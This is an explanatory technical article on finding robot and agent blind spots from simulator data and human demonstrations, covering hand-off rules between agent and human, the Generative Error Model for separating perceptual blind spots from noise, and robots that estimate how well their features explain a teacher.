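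This step requires predicting what the human would do in situations she never demonstrated. If her recordings contain no trucks, the regression has no data on how she reacts to them and will probably predict that she drives as if they weren't there. That prediction suits the experiments, in which the "human" is a second program that learned to act in the demonstration world. A real driver who avoided trucks while demonstrating might handle them well or might brake hard at the sight of one, and the estimated policy would be wrong in both cases.

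### From labels to hand-offs

A simulator can produce far more data than a person can, so a classifier trained on the raw mixture of labels would predict too many human blind spots. Ramakrishnan and colleagues correct for this by estimating how common each kind of state is in the real world. Let α_a be the share of agent blind spots, α_h the share of human blind spots, and α_n the share of states where either party can act safely. They assume that the simulator contains only safe states and human blind spots, and that the demonstration world contains only safe states and agent blind spots. This gives three equations:

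- Share of human blind spots in the simulator data = α_h / (α_h + α_n)
- Share of agent blind spots in the demonstrations = α_a / (α_a + α_n)
- α_a + α_h + α_n = 1

If half of the simulator states have a blind-spot label for the human, and a third of the demonstration states have one for the agent, the solution is α_n = 0.4, α_h = 0.4 and α_a = 0.2. This holds only if the ratio of blind spots to safe states in each data set matches the real world. If the driver demonstrated mostly near ambulances, for example, α_a would be too high. The equations also leave out states where both the human and the agent have a blind spot, which might well include a road with a truck and an ambulance in view.

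The next step repeats examples in the training data until the labels occur in these proportions. Two random forests then learn to predict the probability that a state is a blind spot, one for the agent (p_a) and one for the human (p_h). In the real world, the agent acts if p_a ≤ p_h; otherwise, the human acts.

This rule only compares the two risks, so if p_a is 0.80 and p_h is 0.85, the agent keeps control even though it is probably about to make a serious error. The rule has no option to stop the car. In the 2018 study, the agent asked for help when its own risk passed a threshold, and the oracle was always a safe choice. Ramakrishnan and colleagues chose the comparison rule to test how well the two models locate failures, and they mention alternatives, such as keeping the number of hand-offs low.

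They hand over control instead of retraining the agent on the human's actions because learning a correct policy can take much more data than learning where the current one fails. An agent without the full set of features may also be unable to represent the correct policy. Handing over control also limits the damage from a wrong label, which leads to a mistaken hand-off but does not change the policy.

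### Tests on a fruit game and a highway

The experiments use a new version of Catcher, the fruit-catching game from the 2018 study, and a simulated three-lane highway.

| | Catcher | Highway |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Red and blue fruit, all the same size | Cars and trucks |
| Demonstration world | Blue fruit, large and small | Cars and ambulances |
| What the agent learned to ignore | Size | Ambulances |
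| Agent's blind spots | Large blue fruit | Ambulances nearby |
| Human's blind spots | Small red fruit | Trucks nearby |
| Irrelevant features | 20 for texture | 20 for trees |

In Catcher, each colour and each size has 19 yes-or-no features, one for every position of the paddle relative to the fruit, from −9 to +9. On the highway, cars, trucks and ambulances have 27 features each, which record where the closest vehicle of that type is in the agent's lane and in the lanes on either side. Five more features give the agent's lane.

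Ramakrishnan and colleagues compared their method with the agent acting alone, the human acting alone, and an "optimal" hand-off. For the hand-off, they trained another learner in the real world to choose between the agent's action and the human's, with access to real-world rewards that their method does not have. They plot the average reward and the share of steps on which the agent acted.

The first test varied how many of the blind spots belonged to the agent, and in Catcher it kept the total the same. In both domains, the method did almost as well as the optimal hand-off and much better than either party acting alone. It also left the agent in control more often than the optimal hand-off did. On the highway, rewards fell as the agent's blind spots became more common, since enough ambulances around the car may leave no safe action for either party.

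Another test used all the features, without the selection step. The trees were green in the simulator but red in the demonstrations and the real world, so the method treated red trees as a sign of an agent blind spot. Every real state had red trees, so it always gave the human control and earned no more reward than she did alone. With feature selection and enough demonstrations, the method matched the optimal hand-off. This is good evidence that the selection step can discard features that are merely new. It is less informative about features that predict the human's actions but shouldn't.

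The last test added random errors to the human's behaviour on the highway. The method earned less reward as these errors became more common. Ramakrishnan and colleagues still found it more robust than the alternatives, because it left the agent in control wherever both parties could act. It even beat the "optimal" hand-off, which was trained with a human who made no random errors.

None of these results measures how often the labelling rule is correct. A high reward suggests that the labels were good enough in these games, but the simulated human's errors were easy for the rule to handle. Her systematic errors involved trucks or red fruit, which the simulator contained, so the Q-values there could reveal them. Her other errors were random. The experiments never gave her a habit tied to a feature that the agent ignores.

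### What happens to the verdicts when an assumption fails

In the earlier example of 1,000 states, the policy is wrong in 20 states and the human slips at random in 5% of all states, so 49 of the expected 68 mismatches are slips. The example compares the policy with the human's raw actions, without the smoothing that cloning provides.

Suppose a missing feature is active in 30 states, including all 20 where the policy is wrong. Those 20 states produce 19 mismatches, because the human slips in one of them. In the other 10, slips produce half a mismatch on average. The rule therefore attributes 19.5 mismatches to the agent, and 19 of them (97%) are the agent's errors. It correctly attributes the other 48.5 to slips. Treating every mismatch as the agent's error would be right only 28% of the time.

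Now suppose half of the policy's errors occur in states where no missing feature is active. The feature is active in 20 states, and the policy is wrong in 10 of them. The rule attributes 10 mismatches to the agent, 9.5 of them correctly, so these attributions look as reliable as before. But it attributes another 9.5 of the agent's errors to human slips. Those states get a safe label for the agent and a blind-spot label for the human, when the labels should be reversed.

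In another variation, each of the agent's errors again has an active missing feature, but the human also always makes the same error in 40 further states where the agent is right. A feature that the selection step has picked out is active in all 40. The rule now attributes 59.5 mismatches to agent error, and only 19 of those attributions (32%) are correct.

The effect on safety is larger than these percentages suggest. Assume that the agent hands over control wherever a selected feature is active:

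| | Verdicts against the agent | Share correct | Errors, agent alone | Errors with hand-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every agent error has an active feature | 19.5 | 97% | 20 | 1.5 |
| Half of them have none | 10 | 95% | 20 | 11 |
| The human has a habit in 40 further states | 59.5 | 32% | 20 | 41.5 |

When the human errs out of habit, the hand-off causes twice as many errors as the agent would make alone, because it gives her control in exactly the 40 states where she always goes wrong. The share of correct verdicts is also a poor indicator of missed errors. It falls by only two points when half of them have no active feature, while the number of errors rises from 1.5 to 11.

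Cloning the human would not solve the problem in the third case. A perfect estimate of her usual behaviour would remove all the slips, but 20 mismatches from the agent's errors and 40 from her habit would remain. Blaming the agent for these mismatches would be right only a third of the time.

In the second case, the effect of cloning depends on why no missing feature is active. If the agent has the features it needs but trained badly, the regression can predict the human's correct action from them, so the mismatch remains and the rule attributes it to human error. If the human is responding to something that no sensor registers, the regression can't reproduce her response. It predicts what she usually does in states that look the same. This may well match what the agent does, in which case the mismatch disappears, both the human and the agent are labeled safe, and the agent keeps driving.

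### A feature can predict human actions without justifying them

The selection step keeps a feature if it helps predict what the human does, whether it gives her a good reason to act, as an ambulance does, or triggers a bias. Suppose a driver who was once caught by a speed camera now brakes at every grey utility box beside the road. Removing the boxes from the model makes it worse at predicting her braking, so the selection step keeps them. Each time she brakes at one and the agent doesn't, the rule records a blind spot for the agent.

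If the simulator contained utility boxes, the method would have some protection. The estimated human policy would brake at the simulated boxes too, and the Q-values would show that braking there is costly. The human would then get blind-spot labels in the simulator that conflict with the conclusions drawn from the demonstrations. The method has no such check for features the simulator never contained, such as ambulances. For those features, a real blind spot therefore produces the same evidence as a human habit: a new feature appears, the human reacts, and the agent doesn't.

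Coincidence can have a similar effect. Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues (2025), in *CIVIL*, describe a person teaching a robot arm to pick up a coffee cup that always has a bowl beside it. The bowl's position predicts the person's movements as well as the cup's does, so the robot may learn to reach for a spot next to the bowl. When they tested existing imitation methods on this task, some robots made that mistake and failed once the bowl was gone. When a demonstrator responds to a cue the robot can't see, some other feature may also predict the demonstrator's movements, as the bowl's position did. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026) describes operators who reach with the nearer hand because they can see a block that the robot's first camera image doesn't show.

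Dai and colleagues deal with coincidences by having the teacher mark the objects that matter and describe what she is doing. The robot uses this information to filter its camera images before it learns a policy. Robots trained this way outperformed the alternatives, especially in situations that weren't in the demonstrations. The filter should remove the bowl, because nobody would mark it, but it might keep the utility boxes, since the driver may believe they are a reason to brake.

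Asking for more demonstrations is another way to get evidence about a feature. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes a robot that checks how much each feature varies between demonstrations. If people always keep a cup at the same height, height probably matters to them. If the height varies widely, its importance is unclear, so the robot explains its uncertainty in words and asks for demonstrations that address it. In simulation and in tests with users of a real robot arm, the robot inferred people's goals better with these targeted requests than with random ones. The method helps when a teacher neglected a feature because it was hard to demonstrate. It does not help with habits, because a habit is consistent across demonstrations and the robot therefore treats it as important.

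The 2019 paper argues generally for relying on mismatches. Dangerous states are usually a subset of the states where the agent acts suboptimally, so an agent that predicts mismatches well should flag too many states, which makes the hand-off policy conservative. This holds if the human is safer than the agent in the extra states. In the example with the habit, the human is more dangerous, and flagging extra states doubles the number of errors. Ramakrishnan and colleagues suggest adding occasional reward signals in future work. These would address the problem directly, because they would soon show that no harm results when cars pass utility boxes without braking.

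They also say that the method depends on the features it starts with. If a noisy detector picks up 30% of ambulances, the agent can learn to hand over in those cases, and a better detector would let it hand over in more. The features need not describe the world completely, as long as some of them correlate with the blind spots.

### Real people and current robots

Real people are a less reliable fallback than the simulated human. In the study of robot supervision by Teegavarapu and colleagues, a person's action when taking over had a higher Q-value than the robot's action in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, depending on the participant and task. If humans and robots were equally good, the figure would be about 50%. By the same reference values, people's demonstrations took 1.91 times as many steps to reach the goal as the best actions would have, and their corrections took 3.16 times as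 many. In 30% of the takeovers, the robot ended up further from the goal than it had been at the start. These were simulated arm movements, so the figures may not apply to driving, but they suggest that a mismatch is weak evidence against the robot, even when the person felt strongly enough to step in.

No published work appears to test the 2019 rule on learned visual features or on current robot policies. MIT CSAIL's *Identifying artificial intelligence "blind spots"*, the university's account of the 2018 and 2019 papers, named real cars and robots as the next step. Ramakrishnan and colleagues expected systems that learn directly from images to be difficult, because they have no list of named features to select from. They proposed building a library of high-level features, such as a car detector, from the internals of trained networks.

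The underlying problem is common in current robots. A *vision-language-action model* takes camera images and a written instruction and produces a robot's movements. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) reports that the models it tested kept much of their performance when the researchers removed the instruction. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) explains how training allows this. Suppose that the image almost determines the instruction, because a scene with a cup and a sink nearly always comes with the request to put the cup in the sink. If ε is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains once the image is known, then

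I(action; instruction | image) ≤ H(instruction | image) ≤ ε.

The left-hand side is the information that the instruction adds about the action. When ε is small, a policy that ignores the instruction does almost as well in training as one that uses it, and is simpler to learn. Similarly, an agent in a simulator without ambulances would get no additional reward from using the ambulance feature.

Liu, Sima and colleagues (2026) found in *PerturBot* that more demonstrations of the same kind can raise a robot's success rate while leaving such shortcuts intact. For example, a gripper that has closed on nothing may still lift, because lifting always followed closing in the training data. The 2019 method is meant for cases like this, where the agent ignores important evidence. But a large network trained to imitate the human could ignore the same evidence, and its predictions would then hide the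 mismatches that the rule relies on.

It is also harder to establish which features a large model uses. The 2019 method treats the agent's policy as a black box, but it still needs the set F_a. Researchers can often decode a fact, such as where the cup is, from a network's internal signals, but as *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) points out, the network may not use that fact to choose its action. A more direct test is to change the signal and observe the result. In one experiment the paper describes, researchers took the internal signals for the image from a run with a different instruction and inserted them into the current run. This could redirect the robot's arm to the other target, so the signals did affect the action. Applying the 2019 rule to current robots would probably require tests like this for each candidate feature.

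The closest successor to the method gets around the fixed list of features by having a language model propose new ones. Julie Shah, a co-author of the 2019 paper, also worked on it with Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*. Their system, ALGAE, learns a *reward function*, which scores a robot's path by a weighted sum of features. It repeats four steps:

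1. Compute the path that scores best under the current reward function.
2. Give that path and the human's demonstration to a language model, GPT-4o in the experiments, and ask it for one feature that explains the difference.
3. Have the language model write code that computes the feature from the recorded positions.
4. Fit new weights to the demonstrations and compute a new path. Stop if it is close enough to the demonstration.

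If the robot carries a coffee cup straight over a laptop and the person steers around it, the language model might propose distance to the laptop as a feature. Peng and colleagues moved the relevant objects and then scored the learned rewards from 0 (the worst possible path) to 1 (the best). ALGAE scored 1.00 in three small grid worlds. With a simulated robot arm, it scored 0.93 for keeping the cup away from a laptop but only 0.53 for keeping it away from a person, while random paths scored between 0.34 and 0.38. The stopping rule in the simulated tests relied on the true features, which a robot in someone's kitchen wouldn't have.

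ALGAE is better than the 2019 method at finding features, but it does not determine who is at fault. Its prompts state that the demonstration was correct or successful and that the robot's path was not, so it treats every mismatch as the robot's error. The language model's general knowledge may prevent some absurd explanations, though Peng and colleagues note that the approach works only when that knowledge matches the desired behaviour. Given a recording of the driver who brakes at utility boxes for no reason, the model could easily supply a plausible explanation for the habit.

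## A kitchen experiment: separating what a person cannot perceive from careless errors

A cook who puts salt in a cake may have mistaken it for sugar or may have been careless. Clearer jars would prevent the mix-up but not the carelessness, which calls for practice or fewer distractions. Ramakrishnan, Unhelkar, Kamar and Shah (2021) built the *Generative Error Model* (GEM) to tell these causes apart. The idea goes back to Ramakrishnan's doctoral thesis, which separates human errors caused by flawed observation from those caused by noise or insufficient training.

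The methods described so far compare a policy with a person to find out which is at fault. GEM deals with a single actor, human or machine, whose errors someone has already identified. It estimates which features the actor fails to perceive and how often the actor errs for other reasons.

### How the model explains an error

A *generative model* describes, in probabilities, how the observed data came about. GEM has these variables:

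- **The blind-spot mask, b,** has a 1 for every feature that the actor does not perceive and a 0 for every other feature. It stays the same throughout a recording.
- **The observation, o,** is the true state s without the masked features.
- **The assumed state, ŝ,** is what the actor takes the situation to be. It matches the observation, but the actor has to guess the masked features.
- **The noise rate, ε,** is how often the actor errs for a reason other than perception.
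- **The error label, e,** is 1 if the action is unacceptable in the true state and 0 if it is acceptable.

Suppose, for simplicity, that every noisy step produces an error. Then

P(e = 1 | s, b, ε) = ε + (1 − ε) · q(s, b),

where q(s, b) is the probability that the mask alone leads to an unacceptable action. If a cook cannot tell salt from sugar and picks one at random, q is 0.5 whenever the recipe calls for either. With a noise rate of 10%, she errs in 55% of those steps and in 10% of the steps that involve only flour. This difference between kinds of step is the main evidence for a blind spot.

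### Working back from the errors to the mask

The recording doesn't include what the cook assumed or whether an error was noise, so *exact elimination* sums over every possibility. For each candidate mask and noise rate, it adds up the probabilities of all the assumed states that could have led to the observed label. When the cook needs salt, for example, it adds the probabilities for the case where she assumes the jar holds salt and the case where she assumes it holds sugar. The product of these sums over all steps measures how well that mask and noise rate explain the recording. Bayes' rule then combines this measure with the prior probabilities, and summing over noise rates gives a probability for each mask.

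The number of masks doubles with every feature, from 512 with nine features to more than a billion with 30, and the number of assumed states grows too. *Gibbs sampling* avoids summing over all of them. It starts with a guess for every unknown variable, then repeatedly redraws one variable at a time from its probabilities given the current values of the others. After many rounds, the share of rounds in which a mask appears approximates its probability.

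*Collapsed* Gibbs sampling removes some of the variables by calculation, so the sampler never has to draw them. The noise rate is a natural candidate. With a Beta prior, which behaves like α imaginary noisy steps and β imaginary clean ones, the probability that a step is noisy, before considering its own label, is

(α + n) / (α + β + N),

where n of the N other steps currently count as noisy. With α = 1, β = 9 and 8 noisy steps among 99 others, this is 9/109, or about 8%. The sampler then weighs that figure against how well noise explains the label. One practical risk is that the sampler may get stuck. If it has already put most of the salt errors down to noise, adding salt to the mask explains little more, even when a blind spot with less noise would fit the whole recording better.

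### A colour-blind agent in a grid world

Ramakrishnan, Unhelkar and colleagues tested GEM in a grid world on an agent that could not perceive colour and acted with 10% noise. GEM gave the true mask a probability of 70%, but it estimated the noise rate at 40% instead of 10%.

Including noise still improved the estimate of the mask, and an invented example shows how an inaccurate rate can help. An agent takes 100 steps. In 20 of them it must pick an object of the right colour out of four, and it errs in 16. Colour is irrelevant in the other 80 steps, and it errs in 8. A colour-blind agent that guesses would pick the wrong object 75% of the time even without noise. The table compares how well two explanations fit when someone fixes the noise rate in advance:

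| Fixed noise rate | Colour-blind agent compared with one that perceives everything |
|---|---|
| 0% | Neither explanation is possible |
| 10% | Fits about 660 billion times better |
| 40% | Fits about 675 times better |
| 80% | Fits about 16 times worse |

With a noise rate of zero, neither agent could make the eight errors in steps where colour is irrelevant. To explain them, inference would have to add features to the mask that the agent can in fact perceive. A noise rate of 40% is far too high for this data, but it accounts for these errors and leaves enough difference between the two groups of steps to identify colour as the blind spot. A rate of 80% predicts so many errors that the blind spot is no longer needed to explain them.

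### Cooks who cannot tell salt from sugar

The kitchen study tested GEM on people. The team made salt and sugar indistinguishable to the participants, so the correct mask was known, and recorded 2,420 steps. About 24% were errors. The blind spot caused errors in 7.23% of steps (about 175), and other errors occurred in 16.78% (about 406). Attributing every error to poor perception would have been wrong for about 70% of them.

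GEM identified the exact mask about 30% of the time, compared with 0.2% by chance, which implies about 500 possible masks, as nine features would give. Exact accuracy is a strict measure, because a mask with even one wrong feature counts as a failure. If each of nine entries had the same independent chance of being right, that chance would have to be about 87% to produce 30% exact matches. Even so, anyone who redesigned the kitchen based on GEM's best guess would usually have had at least one feature wrong.

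Ramakrishnan, Unhelkar and colleagues also compared GEM, which estimates the noise rate, with versions that used fixed rates. A fixed rate is only useful if someone can choose a good value in advance, which would have been hard here. If a designer had assumed that people slip in 5% of steps, that rate would have left most of the 406 other errors unexplained, and inference would have tended to attribute them to an inability to perceive features that the participants perceived correctly.

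Many of those errors may not have been random either. Someone who forgets that a recipe needs pepper will make a mistake at the pepper step every time. GEM treats bad training as noise, but its single noise rate assumes that errors are spread evenly over all the steps. Repeated errors at one kind of step therefore look more like a blind spot, and GEM may wrongly add a feature of that step to the mask.

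### When noise and a blind spot fit the same data

Ramakrishnan, Unhelkar and colleagues acknowledge a further problem with estimating the mask and the noise rate together, because a systematic blind spot with little noise can fit the same data as no blind spot with a lot of noise.

Suppose that a recording has 100 steps, each of which calls for salt or sugar, and that the cook errs in 52 of them. Here are two explanations:

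- She can't tell them apart and guesses, with a noise rate of 4%. Her error rate is 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.5 = 0.52.
- She perceives everything, with a noise rate of 52%. Her error rate is 0.52.

Any given sequence of error labels has the same probability under both explanations, so recording 10,000 more steps of the same kind would not help distinguish them. The choice between them would depend entirely on the prior.

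Steps that involve only flour would help distinguish the two explanations. The blind-spot explanation predicts a correct action in 96% of them, compared with 48% for the noise explanation, so each correct flour step doubles the odds in favour of a blind spot, and five in a row raise them 32-fold. One error at a flour step divides them by 13. Knowing which wrong action the cook took also helps, because a blind spot leads her to swap salt and sugar, while carelessness might lead her to pick up anything.

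Educational testing has the same difficulty. Gu and Xu (2017), in *The Sufficient and Necessary Condition for the Identifiability and Estimability*, study the DINA model, in which each student either has or lacks each of several skills. A student who has all the skills a question requires may still slip, and one who lacks some of them may guess correctly. The skill profile resembles GEM's mask. However, the DINA model estimates how common each profile is among many students, while GEM estimates one actor's mask.

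Gu and Xu prove that the data can determine all these quantities only if the test meets three conditions:

1. Every skill has a question that requires that skill alone.
2. At least three questions require each skill.
3. After setting aside one single-skill question per skill, no two skills are required by exactly the same remaining questions.

To show what happens when the third condition fails, they simulated a test with two skills and ten questions. Two questions required one skill each, and the other eight required both. The true guessing rate was 20% on every question. With 100,000 students, one solution put the guessing rates on the two single-skill questions at 19.9% and 20.1%, while another put them at 32.1% and 4.6%. Both solutions had exactly the same fit to the data. The proof does not apply directly to GEM, but it suggests how to plan a recording. The recording should include some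 steps where only the salt-sugar distinction matters, and no two features should matter in exactly the same steps.

If nobody can record better steps, the remaining option is an informative prior, which Ramakrishnan, Unhelkar and colleagues recommend. In *StanBKT*, Pradhan, Pei and colleagues (2026) give the same advice for Bayesian Knowledge Tracing, which tutoring software uses to estimate whether a student has mastered a skill. Changes in its estimated slip, guessing and learning rates can also offset one another, so the researchers provide software that accepts priors and reports the uncertainty of each estimate.

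The chosen slip rate strongly affects how such a model interprets an error. Suppose a student has an 80% chance of having mastered a skill, and students without it guess correctly 20% of the time. If the slip rate is 10%, a wrong answer lowers the probability of mastery to 33%, so the student probably lacks the skill. If the slip rate is 30%, the probability falls only to 60%, so the error was probably a slip.

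A prior for the cook's noise rate could come from separate recordings of flour-only steps. Without such data, a prior that strongly favors low noise rates can make a careless cook appear to have a blind spot.

### Dividing the noise into separate causes

Other work replaces GEM's single noise rate with a more detailed account of human error. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) distinguishes mistakes about the goal, mistakes in planning and mistakes in carrying out the plan, such as dropping a block. The observer allows for all three when inferring the person's goal. However, the model assumes that the person and the observer understand the environment in the same way, so it cannot represent a cook who mistakes salt for sugar.

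Perception and movement can also have separate noise. Straub, Koeppl and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems*, infer how uncertain a person's perception is and what the person is trying to avoid. Someone who takes a detour through a well-lit area may have poor eyesight or may not mind walking. Their method uses the person's movements to track a range of beliefs the person might hold about the surroundings, then finds the parameters that make those movements most likely. In a task of this kind, it separated perceptual uncertainty from how much the person minds moving. It needs correct equations for how the person moves, updates beliefs and weighs what they want to avoid, with only a few parameters left unknown.

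Bhatt, Zhen and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Imitating Human-Robot Motion with Restricted Visual Fields*, estimated how far an agent sees, how wide its field of view is and how often it notices an obstacle within view. In simulation, with 500 recorded paths per setting, they estimated a viewing range of 55 units as 57, and noticing rates of 20% and 80% as 22% and 83%. These estimates are much closer than GEM's, which put a 10% noise rate at 40%, but the problem was easier because the agent's policy was known, and so was either the field of view or the noticing rate while the other was estimated. An observer who knows the policy can tell whether an agent that passes close to an obstacle missed it or accepts a narrow gap. An observer who had to estimate the policy, field of view and noticing rate together could face the same trade-off as GEM.

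### What the observer must already know

GEM relies on three kinds of information that a learner seldom has:

- **The true features.** The mask can only contain features on the observer's list. If a driver slows down because of a siren that no sensor recorded, no mask can represent what happened.
- **The acceptable actions.** Without them, the observer cannot work out which errors a given mask would cause.
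- **The error labels.** Someone has to judge whether each recorded action was acceptable in the true state.

The kitchen team had all three because it designed the task. An instructor watching a trainee in a simulator may also have them. But a robot learns from demonstrations because it doesn't know which actions are acceptable.

The robot could treat its own policy as correct and label every mismatch a human error, but this can hide the robot's blind spot. In the earlier example of 1,000 states, the policy is wrong in 20 and the human errs in 5%. Suppose the policy's errors all occur near ambulances, which it ignores. The 68 mismatches now count as human errors, including the 19 in which she correctly pulled over. Failing to perceive an ambulance cannot explain those 19, because the robot's policy prescribes the same action whether or not an ambulance is present. GEM would probably attribute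 them to noise and raise her estimated noise rate from 5% to about 7%. The 2019 rule for finding ignored features needs no error labels, but only because it assumes that the agent is right whenever no such feature is active.

A robot whose features differ from a person's has difficulty telling that difference from human noise, which *Aligning Robot and Human Representations* (2023) identifies as an open problem. One approach is for the robot to estimate how confident it is that its features can explain what the person does. According to *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans* (2022), when that confidence is low, the robot can discard the person's input, learn less from it, or stop and ask for help with the missing feature.

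## A robot arm that estimates how well it can explain its teacher

Both the 2019 rule for ignored features and GEM work from a fixed list of features, so neither can detect that the list is incomplete. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm that can sometimes detect this. The robot estimates both what a person wants and how well its best guesses explain her behaviour. If every guess fits badly, that is evidence that she cares about something the robot has no feature for. But a person who demonstrates badly can produce the same evidence, as people did in one of the paper's tests.

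### Learning a reward from an imperfect teacher

Behaviour cloning copies a person's actions. *Inverse reinforcement learning* works backwards from her actions to a reward function that would explain them. Here the reward for a path ξ is a weighted sum of features, such as the cup's distance from the table or from a laptop:

R_θ(ξ) = θ₁φ₁(ξ) + θ₂φ₂(ξ) + …

Each set of weights θ is one hypothesis about what the person wants. The person can give evidence about θ by guiding the arm through the whole task (a demonstration) or by pushing the arm while it follows its own plan (a physical correction).

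Nobody guides a robot arm perfectly, so the robot needs a model of human imprecision. The *noisily rational* model, also called the Boltzmann model, makes better paths exponentially more likely:

P(ξ | θ, β) = exp(β R_θ(ξ)) / Σ exp(β R_θ(ξ′)),

where the sum runs over all the paths ξ′ that she could have taken. If β is 0, she picks a path at random. If β is very large, she almost always picks the best one.

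Researchers usually fix β in advance and estimate only θ, which forces the robot to interpret every input as support for some hypothesis. Bobu and colleagues use Bayes' rule to estimate θ and β together, and call β the robot's *situational confidence*. Doubling all the weights in θ and halving β would give the same probabilities, so they keep θ at length 1 to make the β values comparable. The robot flags a problem if the most probable β is below a threshold for every θ.

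### A demonstration that neither hypothesis explains

Suppose the robot considers two hypotheses, that the person wants the cup close to the table or that she wants it clear of the laptop. There are four possible paths, with invented rewards:

| Path | Reward if she cares about the table | Reward if she cares about the laptop |
|---|---|---|
| A: low, over the laptop | 0 | −2 |
| B: high, around the laptop | −2 | 0 |
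| C: low, around the laptop | 0 | 0 |
| D: high, over the laptop | −2 | −2 |

She demonstrates path D because it keeps hot coffee away from her body, which the robot has no feature for. With β = 1, the probability of D under either hypothesis is e⁻² / (2 + 2e⁻²), or about 6%. With β = 0 it is 25%, so random behaviour explains D better than either hypothesis does. If the robot starts with equal belief in both hypotheses and in three values of β, one demonstration leads to these probabilities:

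| Demonstration | Hypothesis | β = 0 | β = 1 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path A | Table | 17% | 29% | 33% |
| | Laptop | 17% | 4% | 0.1% |
| Path D | Table | 40% | 10% | 0.2% |
| | Laptop | 40% | 10% | 0.2% |

Path A is evidence for the table hypothesis and a high β. After path D, the hypotheses are equally likely and β = 0 has a probability of 80%. Four demonstrations of path D would raise that probability to more than 99%.

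A clumsy demonstrator can also produce a low β. If she demonstrates each of the four paths once, the probability of β = 0 is 85%. β is low both when she repeats one odd path, which suggests an unknown purpose, and when her paths are scattered, which suggests noise. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of the human. They also warn that a large enough set of hypotheses will usually contain one that fits, so a more flexible robot needs more varied input to detect that something is missing.

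### Twelve people carry a coffee cup

To test the method on people, Bobu and colleagues had 12 participants guide a seven-jointed arm from a cupboard shelf to just above a table, with a laptop along the way. The robot had features for efficiency, distance to the table and distance to the laptop. It compared 19 sets of weights and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100, with 1,500 computed paths standing in for all the paths a person could have taken. The participants received different instructions in four scenarios:

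| Instruction | Did the robot have the feature? | Result from single demonstrations | Result from all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | High confidence in the right hypothesis for 10 of the 12 | Right hypothesis, fairly high confidence |
| Keep the cup away from your body | No | Low confidence in every hypothesis | Even lower confidence |
| The same, from another starting position | No | High confidence in the laptop hypothesis for some, low confidence for others | Low confidence, with the laptop hypothesis slightly ahead |
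| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | No clear winner in the example shown | Right hypothesis, fairly high confidence |

The first two scenarios went as the team had hoped. In the third, some people who were protecting their clothes also steered around the laptop, so the robot confidently concluded that they cared about the laptop. Bobu and colleagues note that the robot may still perform the original task well. That would change once somebody moved the laptop. A missing feature can go unnoticed if a known one happens to vary with it.

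### A known feature that looked missing

The fourth scenario produced the opposite error. The robot had the right feature, but people demonstrated it in a way that did not fit its model. The feature added up the cup's distance from the table at every point along the path, so the best path was to drop straight to the table and then stay just above it. Most participants instead lowered the cup gradually, which felt more natural but, by the robot's formula, kept the cup too high for most of the way.

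Bobu and colleagues highlight a single demonstration after which several hypotheses that favoured the table had some support, but none stood out as one should when the robot knows the relevant feature. A robot acting on this evidence could easily have concluded that it lacked a feature, when the problem was the demonstration, and asked the person to teach it a feature it already had. With all 12 demonstrations, the robot clearly identified the table hypothesis.

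More demonstrations help because small advantages multiply. Suppose a gradual descent is 1.5 times as probable under the right hypothesis as under its closest rival. One demonstration gives the right hypothesis a probability of 60%, while 12 independent ones raise it to about 99%. The same multiplication would lead the robot to a wrong hypothesis if everyone shared a habit that fitted that hypothesis slightly better. The participants here did share a habit, but the right hypothesis still fitted it best, so the robot recovered.

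The participants also may not have made an error at all. If they wanted a smooth descent, the formula was a poor description of "close to the table" and the robot's designers were at fault. A low β doesn't distinguish this case from the others either.

### Deciding whether to learn from a push

Corrections arrive while the arm is moving, which leaves no time for the full calculation. Bobu and colleagues therefore compare the person's push, u, with the gentlest push that would have changed the robot's features by the same amount, u\*:

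β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²)).

Here k is the number of dimensions of the push and λ is the model's weight on human effort. Someone who wants the cup lower pushes almost straight down and wastes little effort. Someone who wants to turn the cup upright may also change its height, but a much gentler push could have produced the same change in height. If the person's squared effort is 10 and the gentlest such push would have needed 9, the difference is 1. If the gentlest push would have needed only 2, the difference is 8 and β̂ is an eighth as large.

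Another 12 people each pushed the arm after being told what to correct. For these pushes, β̂ was significantly higher when the robot's list included the relevant feature than when it didn't (p = 0.0017). The robot uses these recordings to convert a new β̂ into a probability that its features can explain the push, and it learns less from the push when that probability is low.

In a further study, 12 participants corrected the arm in four tasks, once with a fixed β and once with an estimated β. The arm carried the cup too high in two tasks and at the wrong angle in the other two, and it had the relevant feature in only one task of each pair. The two main measures were *regret*, the difference between the features of the robot's path and those of the path it should have taken, and the total distance the robot's estimated weights moved during learning. A large total suggests that the estimate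 swung back and forth.

When the robot had the feature, the two methods did not differ significantly on either measure. When it lacked the feature, estimating β led to significantly lower regret (p = 0.001) and significantly less movement of the weights (p = 0.0025). Participants also reported less unwanted learning with the estimated β (p = 0.0046), but they did not think the robot understood them better or completed the task better. This makes sense, since a robot without a feature for the cup's angle cannot learn to hold the cup upright. It can only avoid wrongly changing something else, but in doing so it treats the person's justified correction as if it were an error.

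### Why a perfect demonstration can mislead

A learner with too few features can go wrong even if its teacher makes no errors. Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, measure this danger with a quantity they call *teaching risk*:

ρ(A; w\*) = max ⟨w\*, v⟩, over all v with Av = 0 and ‖v‖ ≤ 1.

The vector w\* holds the true reward weights, scaled to length 1, and the matrix A describes which features, or combinations of features, the learner observes. A vector v with Av = 0 is a difference between two behaviours that the learner cannot detect. The teaching risk ρ is the largest change in reward that an undetectable difference of size 1 can produce. If the learner simply lacks some of the features, ρ is the square root of the sum of their squared weights. It is 0 if none of the missing features affect the reward and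 1 if only they do.

Suppose the learner matches the teacher perfectly in the features it observes. The gap between their true rewards is then at most

ρ · ‖μ_teacher − μ_learner‖,

where μ is the total of each feature that a policy is expected to accumulate, with later steps counting for less.

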